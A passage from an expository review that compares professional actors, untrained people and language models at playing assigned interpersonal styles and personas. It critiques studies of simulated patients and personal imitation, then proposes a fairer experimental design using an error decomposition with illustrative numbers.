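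An actor's prompt usually starts with an adjective that corresponds to an octant, followed by a description of the behaviour. In one scene, a citizen talks to a city council member about a proposed zoning law. The actor playing the citizen is told to be "Unassuming", with a humble, deferential tone, and the actor playing the council member is told to be "Decisive", with confidence and authority. Scenes last two to ten minutes, and an hour's session normally contains 10 to 20 of them, so an actor may play most of the octants in an afternoon.

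The description of the dataset includes no check of how well the actors performed their assigned styles. According to the same description, acting quality varied between recording companies. Annotators described people's feelings and visible behaviour at selected moments totalling less than five hours, but they didn't score warmth or dominance.

The labels are also an imperfect target. The researchers estimate that about 10% of the interactions have timing errors or are matched to the wrong prompt. Each label gives the octant, such as high dominance with moderate warmth for the council member, but not how extreme the style should be.

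The dataset therefore shows that professional actors will attempt every region of the circle, including the unpleasant ones. It doesn't yet show how accurately they portray them, and the scenes are too short to show whether an actor would still be cold after an hour.

### Does the performer's own personality show through?

An actor brings their own personality to a role, much as a model brings its default persona. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much of the actor's personality remains. At Tianjin University, they divided 60 adults into introverts and extroverts and asked them to play four roles on four different days. Two of the roles were "a very introverted person" and "a very extroverted person". The others were famous characters from Chinese novels, the withdrawn Lin Daiyu and the boisterous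 Monkey King, Sun Wukong. The participants imagined themselves in each role and then filled in personality questionnaires as that character, without performing for an audience.

The table shows the difference between the two groups' average scores for introversion or extraversion in each role. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Role | Big Five questionnaire | Myers-Briggs questionnaire |
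|---|---|---|
| Lin Daiyu | 2.67 | 2.73* |
| Very introverted person | 2.80 | 1.57* |
| Sun Wukong | 0.57 | −1.57* |
| Very extroverted person | −0.50 | −0.80 |

Wang and colleagues' Big Five results don't support their conclusion that people find it hard to escape their own personality when they play a role. None of the differences was significant, either on the original questionnaire or on three reworded versions. With only 60 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

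The Myers-Briggs results are significant for three roles, but they don't fit the conclusion well either. If introverts carried their introversion into every role, they would score as more introverted than the extroverts in all four, so the differences would all have the same sign. Instead, the difference is positive for both introverted roles and negative for both extroverted ones. Assuming the paper subtracts the groups in the same order throughout, one group played every role more strongly than the other. That would be a difference in how intensely people act, rather than a sign that they carried their own personality into the role.

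Another test compared how far each group moved from its normal scores. The differences were significant, but the two groups were playing different roles, so the result could reflect the characters as easily as the performers. For the smallest move, for example, the paper compares introverts playing Lin Daiyu with extroverts playing Sun Wukong.

Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, played the same roles. The paper tests only whether GPT-4o and DeepSeek differ from each other, which doesn't show whether either model's default persona affects how it plays a role. Comparing their scores in these roles with their scores without a role, from an earlier chapter, gives a rough answer. The extraversion scores below appear to be on the Big Five questionnaire's scale, which runs from 12 to 60.

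| Role | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 46.4 | 6.1 |
| Lin Daiyu | 23.7 | 25.8 | 2.1 |
| Very introverted person | 18.7 | 17.4 | −1.3 |
| Sun Wukong | 56.2 | 59.4 | 3.3 |

DeepSeek is more extraverted than the other model by default, and remains so when playing either fictional character, though by a smaller margin. When playing a very introverted person, it is less extraverted than the other model. A model's default style may therefore partly persist in a role, but two models are far too few to establish this. The paper is also unclear about how many times the models took the questionnaire. It mentions ten runs per role, but its statistics are consistent with 49.

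The study used only questionnaires, so it did not test whether people could act out a character. A shy person might know that the Monkey King would agree with "I am outgoing" but mumble when asked to play him in front of strangers.

### Typed conversations with models and people

Two studies had models and human role-players do the same job through the same text interface. The first, *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), tested AIPatient, a system that plays hospital patients using facts from real medical records. Twenty medical students each took the history of two patients, interviewing each patient once as played by AIPatient and once as played by a trained volunteer without a medical background. The interface hid which was which. The students then rated both on a five-point scale.

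| What the students rated | AIPatient | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the case without contradictions | 4.32 | 4.08 |
| Matched the intended medical condition | 4.24 | 3.90 |
| Showed believable emotions | 4.37 | 3.74 |
| Was coherent, without abrupt shifts | 4.32 | 4.08 |
| Gave answers relevant to clinical questions | 4.27 | 4.23 |

AIPatient scored higher on every line, but only the difference in believable emotions is significant at the usual 5% level. It is surprising that a model did better than people on emotions, though the text format probably helped. A person in pain shows it through their face, voice and breathing, which a chat window doesn't convey. The volunteers had to type any emotion they wanted to show, while a model can easily add a sentence about being frightened. Some students did find AIPatient too wordy.

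Slow typing may also have lowered the volunteers' ratings. Students reported fewer technical difficulties, such as delays, with AIPatient than with the volunteers (4.39 against 3.79), although everyone used the same interface. The most likely reason is that people type more slowly than models. Students may well find a patient less convincing when they have to wait for replies.

The volunteers were not professional actors, and there were only eight or ten of them (the paper gives both numbers). Each would have done four or five of the 40 interviews, so one or two volunteers who acted stiffly could have noticeably lowered the human average. Yu and colleagues also didn't ask the students about warmth or dominance. AIPatient can adopt 32 combinations of Big Five traits, but the test of these measured whether the medical facts stayed the same when the personality changed, not whether the personality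 was recognizable.

The study is decent evidence that a model can match briefly trained amateurs at playing a patient in writing. It provides little evidence about actors who play patients for a living, and none about whether either group could play a domineering patient on request.

In the second study, the role was a real person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Personal Imitation Game, a version of the Turing test in which an interrogator chats by text with two people: a target, whom the interrogator knows well, and an impersonator pretending to be the target. They talk for up to ten minutes about a problem such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and then the interrogator has to pick the real target.

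The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three friends, who took turns in each position. The human impersonators fooled the interrogator in 13 of 30 rounds. An impersonator indistinguishable from the target would succeed about half the time, so untrained people did this rather well.

The AI impersonator ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and played the paper's lead author. Its prompt contained his personality scores, his autobiography, a description of his writing style and relevant excerpts from ten years of his messages. The interrogators were friends of his who didn't know an AI was involved.

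| Choice facing the interrogator | Interrogator chose the AI |
|---|---|
| AI or a friend imitating the author | 7 of 10 rounds |
| AI or the author himself | 7 of 20 rounds |

The AI fooled people in 35% of its rounds against the real author, compared with 43% for the human impersonators in the earlier games. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, and the earlier games had different targets and judges. The samples are too small to say who is the better mimic, and the game tested only one AI target and a model that is now old.

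The interrogators' comments are more informative than their choices, and show another case of caricature, this time of one person's habits. They thought the AI overdid the author's style, with too many emojis and the same "Yo bruh" opening three times. One noticed that it used "let's gooooo" early in the chat, although the author usually saves it for the end.

The AI was also too mild. One interrogator called it incompetent and got no reaction, whereas the author "would've pushed back". Another expected the author to be more proactive. Wellyanto and colleagues list assertiveness among the traits that the AI failed to reproduce, even though its prompt described the author's level of it. Their instruction to stay on topic may be partly to blame, because it would discourage arguing. But one would also expect a friendly, accommodating default persona to err in this direction, and a friend imitating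 the author would have known that he doesn't take insults quietly.

### What learners say about patient actors

Medical schools have used trained actors, called standardised patients, for decades, so students can describe what the actors do well and badly. In *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 students in their fourth to sixth years, all of whom had practised with standardised patients. They also ran three workshops in which the students designed an AI version.

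The researchers conclude that human actors remain essential for important exams, physical presence and subtle social interaction. They recommend AI patients for practice between exams, when a student might want to repeat the same difficult conversation several times. The students also wanted to choose the patient's personality and emotional reactions, which a school can't easily arrange with one actor.

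One student complained that actors "answer too easily or become deliberately vague", which turned the interview into a game of guessing what the actor would reveal. Counsellors similarly complained about SimPatient's lack of resistance. Actors in these sessions have a case to get through and a student to help, so they too have reasons to be more cooperative than a real patient. The teaching situation may therefore explain some of the compliance in simulated patients, whether an actor or a model plays the patient.

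A related paper by Gao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MedEasy*, draws on earlier work in medical education to identify the encounters in which a human body matters most. These involve interpersonal pressure, non-verbal communication or a change in the patient's attitude. Calming an angry patient involves all three. Another 12 students then tried the researchers' AI patient system. They liked being able to repeat a case and review a record of it, but questioned the system's feedback and the lack of some options. The students relied on memories of past sessions with actors, so neither paper is a controlled comparison.

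A voice model can convey some of what text leaves out. In *Beyond Traditional Simulation* (Mukadam, Suresh and Jacobs, 2025), 27 medical students in the UK talked for 15 minutes to ChatGPT-4o's voice mode, which played a difficult patient, an anxious patient or someone receiving bad news. The students gave the scenarios a median rating of 4 out of 5 for realism, but individual ratings ranged from 1 to 5, and students from one of the three universities were much less impressed than those from the other two.

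Several of the limitations students reported were technical, but they also noticed a narrow emotional range. One "felt less pressure than talking to a real person" because the AI has no emotions. The student meant this as praise, and it may help a nervous beginner. But it makes a persona meant to put someone under pressure less effective, and better acting might not fix that, because the student knows nobody is really angry. Students also know that an actor's anger isn't real, but they can still feel embarrassed in front of another person.

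Mukadam and colleagues didn't include a group that practised with actors, so the study can't show how much of this pressure an actor would have created. The study ran between late 2024 and early 2025, and voice models have changed since then.

### What would a fair comparison look like?

None of these studies had observers rate trained actors and models playing the same styles from around the circumplex. AIPatient was compared with amateurs, the Personal Imitation Game covered one man's habits, and the professional actors in *Seamless Interaction* were not compared with models. A direct comparison is feasible, and the weaknesses of these studies suggest how to run it.

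Professional improvisers, untrained people and several models would all get the same written instructions for each of the eight octants, at a moderate and an extreme intensity. The study would need at least a few dozen actors, since results from only eight would largely reflect those individuals. The human participants should also fill in a personality questionnaire beforehand. The researchers could then check whether naturally warm people make unconvincing cold sellers, using ratings of their behaviour rather than a questionnaire filled in as the character.

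Each performer would talk to a trained partner who is friendly in half the conversations and hostile in the rest. The partner would make the same kind of request at the start, middle and end. Text conversations would need a common limit on message length and delay before each reply, so that raters don't mistake fast typing for good acting. A second set of conversations could take place by phone, with voice models. Raters would score warmth and dominance, and separately how believable the person seemed, without knowing the assigned style or whether the performer is a human or a model.

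The researchers could then divide each performer's error into two parts. Let t be the target point on the circumplex, xᵢ the rated point in conversation i, and x̄ the average of the rated points:

average of |xᵢ − t|² = |x̄ − t|² + average of |xᵢ − x̄|²

The first term on the right measures how far the performer's average is from the target, and the second measures how much the performance varies between conversations. Suppose the assigned style is cold and dominant, with warmth −0.8 and dominance 0.6, and the results are as follows (the numbers are invented).

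| | Average warmth | Average dominance | Distance of average from target, squared | Variation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Model | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The actor and the model have the same total error. The actor is cold enough on average but varies a lot, while the model is consistently too friendly. A stronger prompt might correct the model. The actor needs rehearsal, or the experiment needs more conversations to average out the variation.

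For negotiation research, the most interesting style to compare would be one that is both very warm and very dominant. If models can adopt it and untrained people can't, Vaccaro and Curhan are right that AI agents can use styles that ordinary participants can't. If professional actors can adopt it too, combining warmth and dominance is a matter of skill, and the main advantage of models is that thousands of them can negotiate at once for very little money.

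A smaller version could use the actors' improvised scenes in *Seamless Interaction*, which come with transcripts. A language model wrote many of the later prompts in the dataset, so other models could be given the same prompts with little change. Raters could discard scenes that don't match their prompts, then score the actors' transcripts and the models' dialogues for warmth and dominance. The actors would be at a disadvantage, because transcripts leave out raised eyebrows and long pauses. Having other raters score the original videos would show how much of an actor's coldness is in the words.
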